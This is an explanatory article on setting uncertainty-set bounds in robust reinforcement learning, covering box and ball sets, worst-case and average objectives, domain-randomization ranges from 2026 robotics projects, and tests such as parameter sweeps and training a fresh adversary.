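# Setting uncertainty-set bounds in robust reinforcement learning, by hand and automatically

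## What an uncertainty set is and what its bounds do

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the total reward over a run. Most of the theory uses a discounted return, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, for some γ below 1, so that distant rewards matter less. Learning takes many runs, and breaking robots is expensive, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and produces the next state.

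A simulator never quite matches the target environment, where the agent will be used. For example, its friction coefficient may be an estimate, and it may leave out the delay in the motors. The designer's single best model is the nominal environment. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy trained only on the nominal environment can fail catastrophically after small changes. Robust reinforcement learning therefore trains the agent against a whole set of environments, called the uncertainty set. Someone has to choose the set's bounds, which determine which environments it includes.

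### The robust objective

Write θ for whatever may vary about the environment, U for the uncertainty set, and J(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in environment θ. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes θ at its nominal value and maximizes J. The robust problem is

```
max over π  of  min over θ in U  of  J(π, θ)
```

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, the lowest expected return it gets anywhere in U. The outer maximum picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the set as everything that is plausible given the available data, and reads the formula as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and then an adversary, sometimes called Nature, chooses the member of U that gives that policy its lowest expected return. The policy's expected return is therefore at least the worst-case value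 in every environment inside U. A single unlucky run can still fall below that value, and the guarantee does not extend to environments outside U.

In the basic version of the game the adversary moves once, before the run starts, while the policy can react to what happens. This matters more than it may seem. One of Grand-Clément's examples has a state where the agent chooses between two actions, one leading to a payoff of 1 and the other to nothing, and an uncertainty set with just two members, which swap the roles of the actions. A policy that treats every visit to that state alike can do no better than toss a coin each time. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, sees where it ended up, and chooses correctly from then on. At γ = 0.9 the worst-case returns work out at about 2.4 and 4.3. So the price of a wide set depends partly on whether the agent can find out which environment it is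 in. (Computing the inner minimum is another matter: for sets of arbitrary shape it can be NP-hard even for a single fixed policy.)

### Worst case against average case

Much of the practical work in robotics uses a different objective. Domain randomization samples an environment at random from the chosen ranges for each training run and maximizes the average:

```
max over π  of  the average of J(π, θ), with θ drawn from a distribution p over U
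```

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes the typical use, in which a designer who finds friction hard to measure trains the agent over a wide range of friction values, usually drawn uniformly. The agent's average performance can then be high even if it fails in a few environments. This is acceptable if average training performance carries over to the target environment, or if someone can check that it does. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes cases where it is not acceptable, because safety or regulation may require good performance in conditions that carry little weight in the average and there is no adequate way to validate the agent beforehand.

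The worst-case objective depends only on which environments are in the set, while the average-case objective also depends on the distribution inside the bounds. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that a range containing the true value helps little if training almost never samples near it.

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on five simulated robots, varying three physical parameters at once. They scaled the scores so that an agent trained only on the nominal environment gets 0 and M2TD3, which trains an adversary to pick the worst parameter values, gets 1. Domain randomization scored 1.68 on average return and 0.52 on worst-case return. Each method did better than the other on the objective it optimizes, but the worst-case difference is uncertain because the reported spread over ten training runs was more than twice the gap, and on one robot domain randomization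 slightly beat M2TD3 in the worst case too. Neither objective has since replaced the other. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) optimizes the average over a family of simulated drivetrains, while *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic and describes compromises that average over only part of the set.

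### Boxes and balls

The plainest way to write an uncertainty set is one range per parameter. For HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, the hardest such set in the benchmark of Zouitine and colleagues is

```
friction in [0.1, 4.0],  torso mass in [0.1, 7.0],  back thigh mass in [0.1, 3.0]
```

with nominal values of 0.4, 6.36 and 1.53. This is a box set. The ranges are independent, so the set contains every combination, including the lightest torso on the heaviest thigh. The nominal value need not sit in the middle either: here friction can rise tenfold but fall only to a quarter, while the torso can lose nearly all its mass and gain only a tenth.

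The other common form is a ball, which is defined in terms of transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action) rather than physical quantities. It contains all transition probabilities within a distance σ, the radius, of the nominal ones. Chi and colleagues use total variation as the distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

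*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with four next states and nominal probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2). A ball of radius 0.1 in total variation around these probabilities excludes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is 0.6 away, and includes (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15), which is exactly on the edge. Suppose the four states are worth 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the nominal expected value is 27. An adversary with radius 0.1 moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value to 24. In the standard version, the adversary can do this separately for every state and action, so the losses accumulate over a run.

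At radius zero, the robust problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. The effect of a large radius depends on the distance used. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares distributions by the logarithm of their ratio, so putting all the probability on a next state with nominal probability p gives a divergence of log(1/p). In the four-state example, the rarest state has p = 0.1 and the divergence is about 2.3. Once the radius reaches log(1/p) for the rarest possible transition, the adversary can choose any next state that the nominal model allows, and the nominal probabilities no longer matter. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) calls this a worst-path problem. *ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the states are. A radius of 0.1 therefore can't be interpreted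 without knowing which distance it refers to. An engineer can check a friction range against a measurement but has no equally direct way to check a radius.

Theorists call an uncertainty set "rectangular" when the adversary may choose the transition probabilities independently for each state and action, as in the ball above. Despite its shape, a box over friction and mass is usually not rectangular in this sense, because a single friction value applies to all states.

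### What can vary

Friction and mass, the usual examples, are part of the dynamics, which is how the environment responds to actions. Designers also commonly randomize motor strength, contact properties and time delays, according to the course notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lists observations, actions and rewards as other things that can be perturbed. Perturbed observations represent noisy or biased sensors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two ways to perturb actions. The environment either replaces the agent's action with a corrupted one with a fixed probability, or always carries out a blend of the two. The bound is that probability in the first case and the weight in the blend in the second.

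Layouts can vary too. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) randomizes the background, lighting, distracting objects on the table, table height and camera position, and finds that randomizing the last two helps most on real robots. Events can vary in timing as well as size. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) push their simulated humanoid in a random direction every four seconds, changing its speed by up to 0.5 m/s. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) had a second learner decide how to push, with a cap on the force. The arrangement of a room, or the order in which things go wrong during a shift, has no obvious lowest and highest value, as table height does.

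### A worked example

In this invented example, a robot has to cross a floor with friction coefficient μ and can learn one of two policies. The bold policy moves fast and returns 100 if μ is at least 0.5, but it slips and returns 0 if μ is lower. The cautious policy moves slowly and returns 60 if μ is at least 0.3, and 0 if μ is lower. The designer has to choose the range of μ for training.

| Range for μ | Worst case, bold | Worst case, cautious | Average, bold | Average, cautious |
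|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| [0.3, 1] | 0 | 60 | 71 | 60 |
| [0.1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 56 | 47 |

The averages assume uniform sampling. The bold policy has the better worst-case score on [0.5, 1], and the cautious policy has the better one on [0.3, 1], though only the designer's lower bound differs between the two rows. On [0.1, 1] both policies score 0, as would a robot that never moved, so the worst-case objective no longer distinguishes them. The set now includes floors that neither policy can cross, and the worst-case score depends only on those floors. For this reason, some methods restrict the adversary to feasible environments, where some policy can succeed.

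The bold policy has the higher average on all three ranges, but choosing by average still depends on the bounds. If the lower bound stays at 0.3 and the upper bound drops from 1 to 0.7, the bold policy's average falls to 50 while the cautious policy's stays at 60, so the cautious policy is chosen instead. The worst-case scores don't change, because the range still includes the slipperiest floor. A designer who uses averaging and adds easy environments to be safe can therefore end up with a bolder agent.

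A compromise is to average over only the worst part of the range. Pinto and colleagues' method starts from an objective of this kind. The bold policy averages 43 over the worst half of [0.3, 1], and the cautious policy averages 60. Over the worst half of [0.1, 1], they average 11 and 33, so this objective still distinguishes the policies where the strict worst case cannot. The designer must choose the fraction to average over as well as the range.

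The drawback of each choice depends on the target environment. If the real floor has μ = 0.4, a robot trained on [0.5, 1] falls over. If the floor has μ = 0.8, worst-case training on [0.3, 1] loses 40 points by guarding against floors the robot never walks on. This loss is called conservatism, and it is worth accepting only if slippery floors are a real possibility.

### Too narrow, too wide, and outside the set

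The same pattern appears on a humanoid robot. Cha and colleagues trained walking policies with domain randomization over narrow, intermediate and wide ranges. The narrow set had friction between 0.8 and 1.2 and delays of up to 5 ms, and the wide set had friction between 0.4 and 1.6 and delays of up to 15 ms. The error in tracking a commanded forward speed was 0.345 m/s with the narrow ranges, 0.201 m/s with the intermediate ones and 0.265 m/s with the wide ones. The error was thus about 70% higher with the narrow ranges than with the intermediate ones, and about 30% higher with the wide ranges. Cha and colleagues had tuned the intermediate ranges, so these would be expected to do best, and sideways and turning motion hardly differed between the three. They attribute the higher error with the wide ranges to conservative behavior. Their objective was average-case, so conservatism can arise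 even without optimizing for the worst case. A single policy that has to cope with very different bodies and floors may settle on movements that are tolerable for all of them.

With even wider bounds, learning breaks down. Pinto and colleagues noted in 2017 that very large forces make training unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from succeeding. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that never succeeds gets no feedback about which of its attempts came closer. They show a milder failure in a grid world with a goal in one corner and penalty cells along the way, where standard robust planning with a rather large uncertainty set produces an agent that avoids the path to the goal altogether. They also give the example of a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross.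 Strong disturbances are harmless in open ground because the agent can recover, but on the bridge they make the task impossible. A single radius for the whole environment can therefore be too small in one place and too large in another.

An uncertainty set that comes close to the real environment but does not contain it may not keep the agent safe. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case with two actions and a cap on accumulated cost, in which every training simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment. Domain randomization chooses the first action because it earns more reward, whatever distribution the designer picks over the simulators. In the real environment, the first action exceeds the cap and only the second is safe. Enforcing the cap in the worst case over a set that contained the real environment would have ruled out the first action.

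## Setting the bounds by hand

Designers still mostly choose the bounds themselves. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, reviewed 232 works published up to November 2026 and found that ranges for domain randomization are still set largely by trial and experience. The designer lists the parameters that may vary, gives each a nominal value, and sorts them by how well they are known. The designer then chooses a range width and a sampling rule for each parameter, trains an agent, tests it, and adjusts the ranges. Papers often print only the resulting table of ranges.

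### Listing the parameters and fixing nominal values

The list can be short or long. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a two-wheeled robot in simulation and then had it race down a kilometer of mountain-bike trail in Zurich. Their table of randomized quantities has ten lines. Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, trained a two-armed kitchen robot, and their table has 41 lines, covering everything from the mass of objects to the color temperature of the lamps. (Their robot learns by imitating simulated demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but its simulator needs ranges all the same.)

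Every randomized parameter needs tuning, which is a reason to randomize only a few. Jenelten and colleagues randomized far fewer parameters, over wider ranges, than an earlier project on the same robot, and found the result easier to tune and quicker to refine. They left out the actuator gains, which set how hard a motor corrects a joint that is off target, because randomizing them brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

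Some ranges in such a table are chosen to help training rather than to reflect uncertainty about the real world. Jenelten and colleagues start the simulated bicycle at a random forward speed of up to 2 m/s because this lets the agent discover stable riding almost immediately.

Engineers measure nominal values directly where they can, for example by weighing the robot. For quantities they can't measure directly, such as the friction inside a joint, they use system identification, which means sending the same commands to the real robot and the simulator and adjusting the simulator until the movements agree. Baik and Lee ran 4,096 simulated copies of their robot in parallel, each with different parameter values, and compared them with recordings of the real one. They kept the best match, provided its hand always stayed within 3 cm and 0.2 radians of the real hand's path and its joint angles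 also stayed close. On ten further movements, the mean position error was 13 mm, compared with 83 mm with the default values.

The parameters now fall into three groups: those measured with a known error, those estimated from system identification, a data sheet or a similar robot, and those that are unknown, such as the floors in a building that nobody on the team has visited. For a team with a simulator and little real data, He and Xu recommend correcting whatever dynamics can be measured and randomizing only the remaining error. They cite a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough, so its designers had to improve the motor model before randomizing the remaining uncertainty. If the simulated motor responds incorrectly, no range of friction or mass will include the real robot's dynamics.

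### Choosing a width for each range

For a measured parameter, the natural width is the measurement error plus however much the parameter will change in use. A scale accurate to 0.1 kg justifies a range of 0.1 kg either way. If the robot will also carry parcels of up to 2 kg, the upper bound should rise by 2 kg and the lower bound should stay the same. *LocoWM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies the body mass of a wheeled four-legged robot, which carries loose objects on its back, by between −1 and +2 kg. The uneven range would suit that job, though the paper does not give this as the reason for choosing it.

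A data sheet may give a tolerance for an estimated parameter, for example that a motor's strength is within 10% of the stated value. The manufacturer has tested this figure and is accountable for it. But the figure usually describes new parts under test conditions, so a designer who expects wear or heat has to add a margin.

Bounds are also often set by convention. Jenelten and colleagues use the standard randomization functions in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's toolkit for training robots in simulation, and their sensor-noise levels mostly follow those of the earlier project on the same robot, with some tuning. Copied ranges have produced a working robot before, and they keep results comparable between projects. But the original reason for a range, if there was one, tends to get lost, and the new robot may operate in a quite different environment.

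When nothing is known, the designer can look for the widest range that still trains. This means starting narrow and widening the range from one training run to the next, until performance in the nominal environment drops too far or learning fails. The method requires no knowledge of the target environment and buys as much coverage as the agent can manage. Its weakness is that the stopping point depends on the learning algorithm, the size of the network and the training time. A bigger network might allow a wider range next year although the floors have stayed the same. (Automatic domain randomization does this widening by algorithm during a single run.)

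### Choosing how to draw the values

A uniform distribution is the usual default, but over a wide range it can undersample the conditions the designer cares about. In *CoRe-MoE*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk and run with static friction, which resists the start of sliding, between 0.1 and 3.0. If the draws are uniform, 69% of the simulated surfaces have friction above 1.0 and only 14% below 0.5, so a designer who widened the range to prepare for slippery floors would train mostly on very grippy ones. Log-uniform draws, which give every doubling of the value the same probability, would put 47% of the surfaces below 0.5.

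Log-uniform sampling suits any parameter that acts as a multiplier. Baik and Lee sample light brightness this way, from about a third of the nominal value to nearly three times it. Zhao and colleagues do the same for actuator gains between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal, but the choice of distribution hardly matters over such a narrow range.

For a measured parameter, a normal distribution is often more realistic, since small errors are more common than large ones. Baik and Lee draw cabinet heights from a normal distribution with a mean of 85 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, so about 95% of cabinets are between 79 and 91 cm high. A normal distribution has no endpoints, so the designer still has to choose bounds before using it for worst-case training.

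Some parameters constrain each other. For example, dynamic friction, which acts once a surface is sliding, should not exceed static friction. Jenelten and colleagues allow both to range from 0.5 to 1.2. By default, Isaac Lab draws the two independently and, if dynamic friction is higher, lowers it to the static value. With uniform draws this happens half the time, so half the simulated surfaces have equal coefficients. Jenelten and colleagues instead draw the dynamic value first, then the static value from the part of its range above that. They also considered drawing pairs uniformly from all the allowed combinations, but this would have made low dynamic friction more common, with average dynamic friction of 0.73 instead of 0.85.

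The designer also decides how often to redraw each value. Zhao and colleagues draw the body's mass once for each simulated robot, draw new actuator gains at the start of each run, and add pushes at intervals during the run. A policy with memory can adapt to a mass that stays fixed, but it has no time to adapt to a sudden push.

### Training, testing and adjusting

Simulation alone may not show whether the ranges helped. When Jenelten and colleagues tested policies in simulation, those trained without randomization were slightly slower than those trained with it but otherwise performed about as well. The ranges are meant to cover differences between the simulator and the real robot, so most of the evidence has to come from tests on the robot itself.

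That makes each adjustment slow. In 2019 OpenAI's robotics team wrote that an earlier robot hand, trained in simulation with hand-set ranges, had needed a lot of manual tuning. The team had gone back and forth between redesigning the randomization in simulation and checking the result on the hardware. According to He and Xu, from about 2021, running both the physics and the learning on one graphics processor made simulation 100 to 1,000 times faster, and researchers could train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Tests on the physical robot have not sped up comparably, so they now take up a larger share of the tuning time.

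Jenelten and colleagues describe one such adjustment in unusual detail. Their bicycle represents the ground as a grid of 256 points, and a camera system labels each point as trail or not trail, sometimes wrongly. Among the system's mistakes during development, they found three kinds: isolated wrong labels at the edge of the trail, whole blocks missing where something hid the ground, and more errors farther away. They built each kind into the simulator. Any label flips with a probability of 4%. With a probability of 20%, a block of consecutive rows loses all its trail labels. Trail labels also flip with a probability that rises from zero in the nearest row to 20% in the farthest.

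They set these numbers by judgment and calibrated them during indoor races. Policies trained with the full noise model then worked both indoors and on the outdoor trail without further changes. They did not test the three kinds of noise separately, so it is unknown whether all three were necessary or whether 10% would have worked as well as 20%. Still, they based the form of the noise on errors they had observed, whereas many published ranges have no such basis.

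The way a robot fails a test suggests what to check. He and Xu advise checking whether the ranges are unnecessarily broad if the robot moves too cautiously. If it fails abruptly, they advise comparing real and simulated movements to find dynamics that the simulator lacks.

### Ranges published in 2026

The table compares ranges from four projects that all ran their policies on real robots without further training on the hardware. A multiplication sign marks a factor applied to the nominal value.

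| Project | Static friction | Mass | Actuator gains | Pushes (change in speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenelten and colleagues, bicycle robot | 0.5 to 1.2 | × 0.9 to 1.1 | not varied | up to 0.6 m/s |
| Zhao and colleagues, four legs with wheels | 0.5 to 1.0 | −1 to +2 kg | × 0.8 to 1.2 | up to 0.5 m/s forward or back, 0.3 m/s sideways |
| Huang and colleagues, humanoid | 0.1 to 3.0 | −5 to +5, no unit given | × 0.9 to 1.1 | up to 0.2, no unit given |
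| Baik and Lee, kitchen robot | objects 0.2 to 0.6, robot 0.7 to 1.0 | objects 0.1 to 0.5 kg | × normal, standard deviation 0.1 | none listed |

The two papers on legged robots differ most in their friction ranges. Zhao and colleagues set the highest value at twice the lowest, while Huang and colleagues set it at thirty times the lowest. Yet Huang and colleagues call their randomization moderate and refer to small perturbations of mass and friction. Their range for actuator gains is half as wide as that of Zhao and colleagues, so they do not simply prefer wider ranges.

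Some of the difference may reflect the tasks, since the humanoid has to run over outdoor ground and climb stairs, while the wheeled robot has to keep its load level. Some may also come from the simulators, which calculate the friction of a contact from the coefficients of both surfaces, for example by averaging or multiplying them. The same coefficient in two tables can therefore mean different amounts of grip.

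None of the four projects explains its friction limits. Jenelten and colleagues come closest by arguing for few parameters and wide ranges, but that argument would support 0.4 to 1.3 just as well as 0.5 to 1.2. Huang and colleagues aim generally to help the policy work in the real world, Zhao and colleagues want their basic walking policy to be reusable under varied conditions, and Baik and Lee want to cover the mismatches that remain after system identification. These are reasons to randomize, but they don't determine how wide the range should be. Success on hardware doesn't determine it either, since a range of 0.5 to 1.0 and a range of 0.1 to 3.0 both produced robots that worked. A designer who copies one of these ranges knows only that it was good enough for a particular robot, task and learning algorithm.

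### Force limits, noise budgets and radii

All four projects train for the average case. With uniform draws, the humanoid of Huang and colleagues encounters friction below 0.2 in about 3% of cases, whereas an adversary could choose 0.1 every time. A range taken from domain randomization therefore needs its endpoints rechecked before it is used for worst-case training.

When an adversary pushes the robot, as in Pinto and colleagues' method, the bound is the maximum force of the push. Experimenters set it separately for each simulated robot and lower it where training fails. This is another way of choosing the "widest range that still trains", and it has the same weakness.

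A limit on a push is easier to judge as a change in speed than as a force. Zhao and colleagues tested a humanoid carrying an object on a tray, using pushes that lasted 0.1 seconds. They limited the change in speed along each axis to 0.5 m/s for pushes on the robot and 0.3 m/s for pushes on the object. The force is the mass times the change in speed, divided by the duration of the push, so these limits correspond to 200 newtons for a 40 kg robot and 1.5 newtons for a 0.5 kg object. A single force limit for both would either leave the robot undisturbed or throw the object off the tray.

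The limit must also cover how often the adversary may push. Jenelten and colleagues change their bicycle's velocity by up to 0.6 m/s with each push and wait 2 to 12 seconds between pushes, while their policy acts 50 times a second. An adversary that applied the largest push at every policy step could accelerate the bicycle at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity.

A designer can choose the force limit by measuring what a trained robot can withstand. Zhao and colleagues mapped how often their wheeled robot kept its load under pushes of different strengths and directions, and marked the line where it succeeded half the time. They used the map to compare controllers, but a designer could also use such a map to set the force limit near that line.

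For an adversary that corrupts what the agent observes, the bound is the largest error it may add to each reading. The random sensor noise used in published work is a starting point, though again the numbers vary. Jenelten et al. and Zhao et al. both add errors of up to 0.01 radians to joint angles, but for joint speeds the limit is 0.15 radians per second in Jenelten et al. and 1.5 in Zhao et al.

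An error budget that is mild when the errors are random can be severe when an adversary chooses them. The bicycle's grid also gives the height of the ground at its 256 points, with a random error of up to 8 cm at each. Because the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average over the grid is typically wrong by only about 3 mm. An adversary with the same budget could raise all 256 readings by 8 cm and make the whole patch of ground seem higher than it is. Jenelten and colleagues account for shared errors separately, with a drift of 5 cm. A designer who converts random noise into an adversary's budget should likewise set one limit for each reading and a smaller one for errors that all the readings share.

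The radius of a ball is the hardest of these bounds to set by hand. One approach is to start from an event whose worst plausible rate someone can state. Suppose a gripper drops its object in 2% of attempts in the nominal environment, and the designer wants to be safe up to 7%. In total variation, that is a radius of 0.05. In Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is

```
0.07 × log(0.07 / 0.02)  +  0.93 × log(0.93 / 0.98)  =  0.039
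```

The designer then checks what the same radius allows for other objects. For a heavier object with a nominal drop rate of 20%, the total variation radius lets the adversary raise the rate to 25%, and the Kullback–Leibler radius to about 32%. For an object that the nominal model never drops, the total variation radius allows a drop rate of 5%. A Kullback–Leibler radius of any size allows none, because this distance never admits an event that the nominal model rules out. If one of these figures looks absurd, the designer can change the radius, switch to the other distance or use different radii for different states. If data from the target environment are available, the designer can instead calculate the radius from a formula.

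### The case for hand-set bounds

Setting the bounds by hand is hard to improve on when there are only a few parameters and they are well understood. It needs no second learner and no data beyond ordinary measurements. The bicycle robot averaged 3.26 m/s on its trail with a ten-line table of ranges that its designers had filled in by hand. More elaborate methods might have found better ranges, but their own settings would also have needed tuning.

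Hand-set bounds are also easy to read. A safety engineer who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can check whether a friction range covers a wet section of trail, and anyone can notice that 0.1 to 3.0 is an odd range to call a small perturbation. A learned generator of environments has no written range to check in this way.

Auditing takes a little more, because the auditor needs to know where each range came from. None of the four published tables has a column for that. Adding one costs almost nothing, as in this invented record for a delivery robot:

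```
parameter        nominal   range         basis
payload          0 kg      0 to 2 kg     product specification
motor strength   × 1.0     × 0.9 to 1.1  data sheet tolerance
floor friction   0.7       0.4 to 1.0    unknown; widest range that still trained
```

An auditor can check the first two lines against documents. The third is based on what the agent could learn, not on any measurement of a floor, so it is the one to test first.

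## How to tell that the bounds are wrong

The delivery robot's friction range of 0.4 to 1.0 could leave out floors that the robot will meet, or include so many difficult floors that the robot becomes slow on all of them. Friction might also hardly affect this robot, in which case randomizing it only makes training harder. The table lists the signs of each problem and a test for it. The last row covers an agent that never learned to handle the set it trained on, which is easy to mistake for bad bounds.

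| Problem | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Range too narrow | Return drops sharply just outside the range | Sweep the parameter past both bounds |
| Range too wide | Return at the nominal values falls, behavior turns passive, or learning stalls | Retrain with a narrower range; train a specialist on the hardest setting |
| Parameter irrelevant | Removing its randomization changes nothing | Retrain with the parameter fixed at its nominal value |
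| Set not learned | The agent copes with its training adversary but not with a new one | Train a fresh adversary against the frozen policy |

### Sweeping a parameter past its bounds

A sweep runs a finished policy in many environments without training it further:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Choose values of the parameter from well below the lower bound to well above the upper one, including both bounds and the nominal value. Keep the other parameters nominal.
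3. Run the policy many times at each value. Record the return and something plainer, such as how often the robot falls.
4. Repeat this with policies from several training runs, and with a policy trained only in the nominal environment.

For the delivery robot, the share of completed deliveries might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Floor friction | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
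|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 0.4 to 1.0 | 5% | 40% | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Trained on 0.7 only | 0% | 5% | 30% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The success rate falls sharply just below the lower bound. Every policy fails somewhere, so this matters only if the buildings have floors with friction near 0.3, which someone can check with a friction meter. The success rate doesn't change just above the upper bound, so that bound's exact position is unimportant. The second row shows that randomization raised the success rate at a friction of 0.4 from 30% to 95%, but lowered it by two percentage points on the nominal floor.

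Sweeping one parameter at a time can miss bad combinations, so researchers often vary two together and plot the returns as a heat map. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends also testing sensor conditions and delays that the agent did not encounter in training.

A policy can also fail when every parameter is within its range. In 2020, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* described a simulated one-legged hopper trained with the friction of its whole body multiplied by a single number between 0.7 and 1.3. The experimenters then gave some body parts the lowest multiplier and others the highest. The average return was 2,662 over the training range and 1,636 on these mixed cases. A hopper trained without randomization did worse on both, scoring 1,182 and 472. Widening the range would not have added the mixed cases to the training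 set, because one number would still have controlled the whole body.

Sweeps in simulation also miss problems caused by whatever the simulator leaves out. Jenelten and colleagues trained a bicycle policy without randomization or sensor noise. In simulation, 88% of the robots running it survived the hardest trails, compared with 78% of those running a policy trained with randomization. But the real robot vibrated strongly and fell at once when it ran the policy trained without it.

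*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with domain randomization across 4,096 parallel simulations. Policies had significant trouble on the real robot until the team added a model of the missing motor behavior, a neural network fitted to recorded joint movements. The team did not compare narrow ranges with wide ones, so this does not show that wider ranges do harm. In the closest direct comparison, on the humanoid of Cha and colleagues, both the narrow and the wide ranges increased the error in forward speed.

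### Checking whether a range is too wide

The basic test is to train a second agent on a narrower range, with the same algorithm and amount of training, and compare the two at the nominal values. If the narrow agent is faster or more precise there, the difference shows how much performance the first agent loses at those values by training on the wider range.

Before blaming conservatism, the designer should check that training worked by comparing the agent with one trained only in the nominal environment. In the 2020 study, an agent controlling a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, trained with friction multipliers between 0.1 and 0.9 and scored 3,864 on average over that range. An agent trained without randomization scored 5,659. Conservatism can't explain the gap, because the randomized agent was supposed to maximize average return over the range, and a policy with a much higher average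 existed. The randomized agent had learned to do well at low friction and badly elsewhere.

The experimenters then tried friction multipliers between 0.5 and 1.5, and domain randomization became the most robust method they tested. The old range had covered mostly slippery surfaces and left out the nominal friction, a multiplier of 1. It was slightly narrower than the new range, so excessive width was not the problem. The experimenters partly blamed optimization difficulties.

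Training logs can show that learning has stalled because an adversary is too strong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, sampled 50,000 training steps from a simulated walker and plotted its height, posture and speed. Under a standard adversary, many of the samples showed the walker low, tilted and barely moving. Returns rose when the adversary was made to ease off whenever the walker was close to falling, and fell when it was made to push harder at those moments. A designer can log the share of training time the agent spends in such states and lower the adversary's force limit if that share keeps growing.

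### The cart-pole experiment

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, compared several choices of range on a real machine. A motor-driven cart on a short track has to swing a hanging pendulum upright, where a second controller takes over and balances it. They trained swing-up controllers in simulation, some with ranges that started at zero and widened over the first 100 or 500 training runs. They tested each controller 100 times, for seven simulated seconds per run, under rising levels of disturbance, and then tried all of them on the real cart.

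| Randomized in training | Widened gradually | Reached upright, no noise | Reached upright, severe noise | Worked on the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two controllers) | – | 100 and 100 | 83 and 82 | no |
| All parameters, ±10% | yes | 100 | 88 | no |
| All parameters, ±10% | no | 100 | 0 | no |
| Four parameters, ±10% | yes | 100 | 88 | no |
| Four parameters, ±10% | no | 0 | 0 | no |
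| Three parameters, ±5% | yes | 100 | 100 | yes |

Without noise, six of the seven controllers succeeded in every simulated run, yet only one of them worked on the real cart. Their simulated results differed more under severe noise. The difference between 83 and 88 successes is small enough to be chance, so randomizing every parameter by 10% had no clear advantage over randomizing none, but the controller with three narrow ranges did better than both. On the real machine, it usually took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pendulum up and balanced. One of the controllers trained with all parameters randomized kept the pendulum swinging for 200 seconds without getting it upright.

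The experiment does not show that 5% is a better width than 10%, because the successful controller differed from the others in both the number of parameters and the width of their ranges. Xu and Tran had also used a sensitivity analysis to help pick its three parameters. They trained only one controller for most settings and describe their hardware tests as limited. The row for all parameters and no gradual widening seems to contain an error, because it reports zero successes under severe noise but an average time to reach upright of 2.88 seconds.

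Even at the severe level of the simulated tests, the listed variation in the parameters was only 0.1%, far less than the 5% or 10% used in training, so the tests mostly measured the effect of sensor and motor noise. Varying the same parameters by up to 15% or 20% would have been a better test of whether the training ranges were too narrow.

Return was also a poor guide to success. Without noise, the controller with four parameters and no gradual widening had an average reward of about −915, better than the −1,329 of the same controller with gradual widening. Yet the version without widening never brought the pendulum near upright, while the version with it did so every time. A sweep should therefore record whether each controller succeeds, as well as its return.

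### Training a fresh adversary against the frozen policy

An agent trained against an adversary may finish training with a high return only because it has learned to beat that one opponent. Suppose a robot learns to walk east while the adversary always pushes it from the north. The robot learns to lean north, so a push from the south knocks it over, even though the bounds allowed both pushes.

To test for this, the designer freezes the policy and creates a new adversary with random initial weights and the same bounds. The adversary then trains until it can't lower the agent's return any further. The designer repeats this from several random starts and keeps the lowest return. The result is still optimistic, because

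```
worst-case return of π  ≤  return of π against any adversary within the bounds
```

and a better adversary may exist. A large drop shows that the agent is fragile, but the absence of a drop could also mean that the adversaries were weak.

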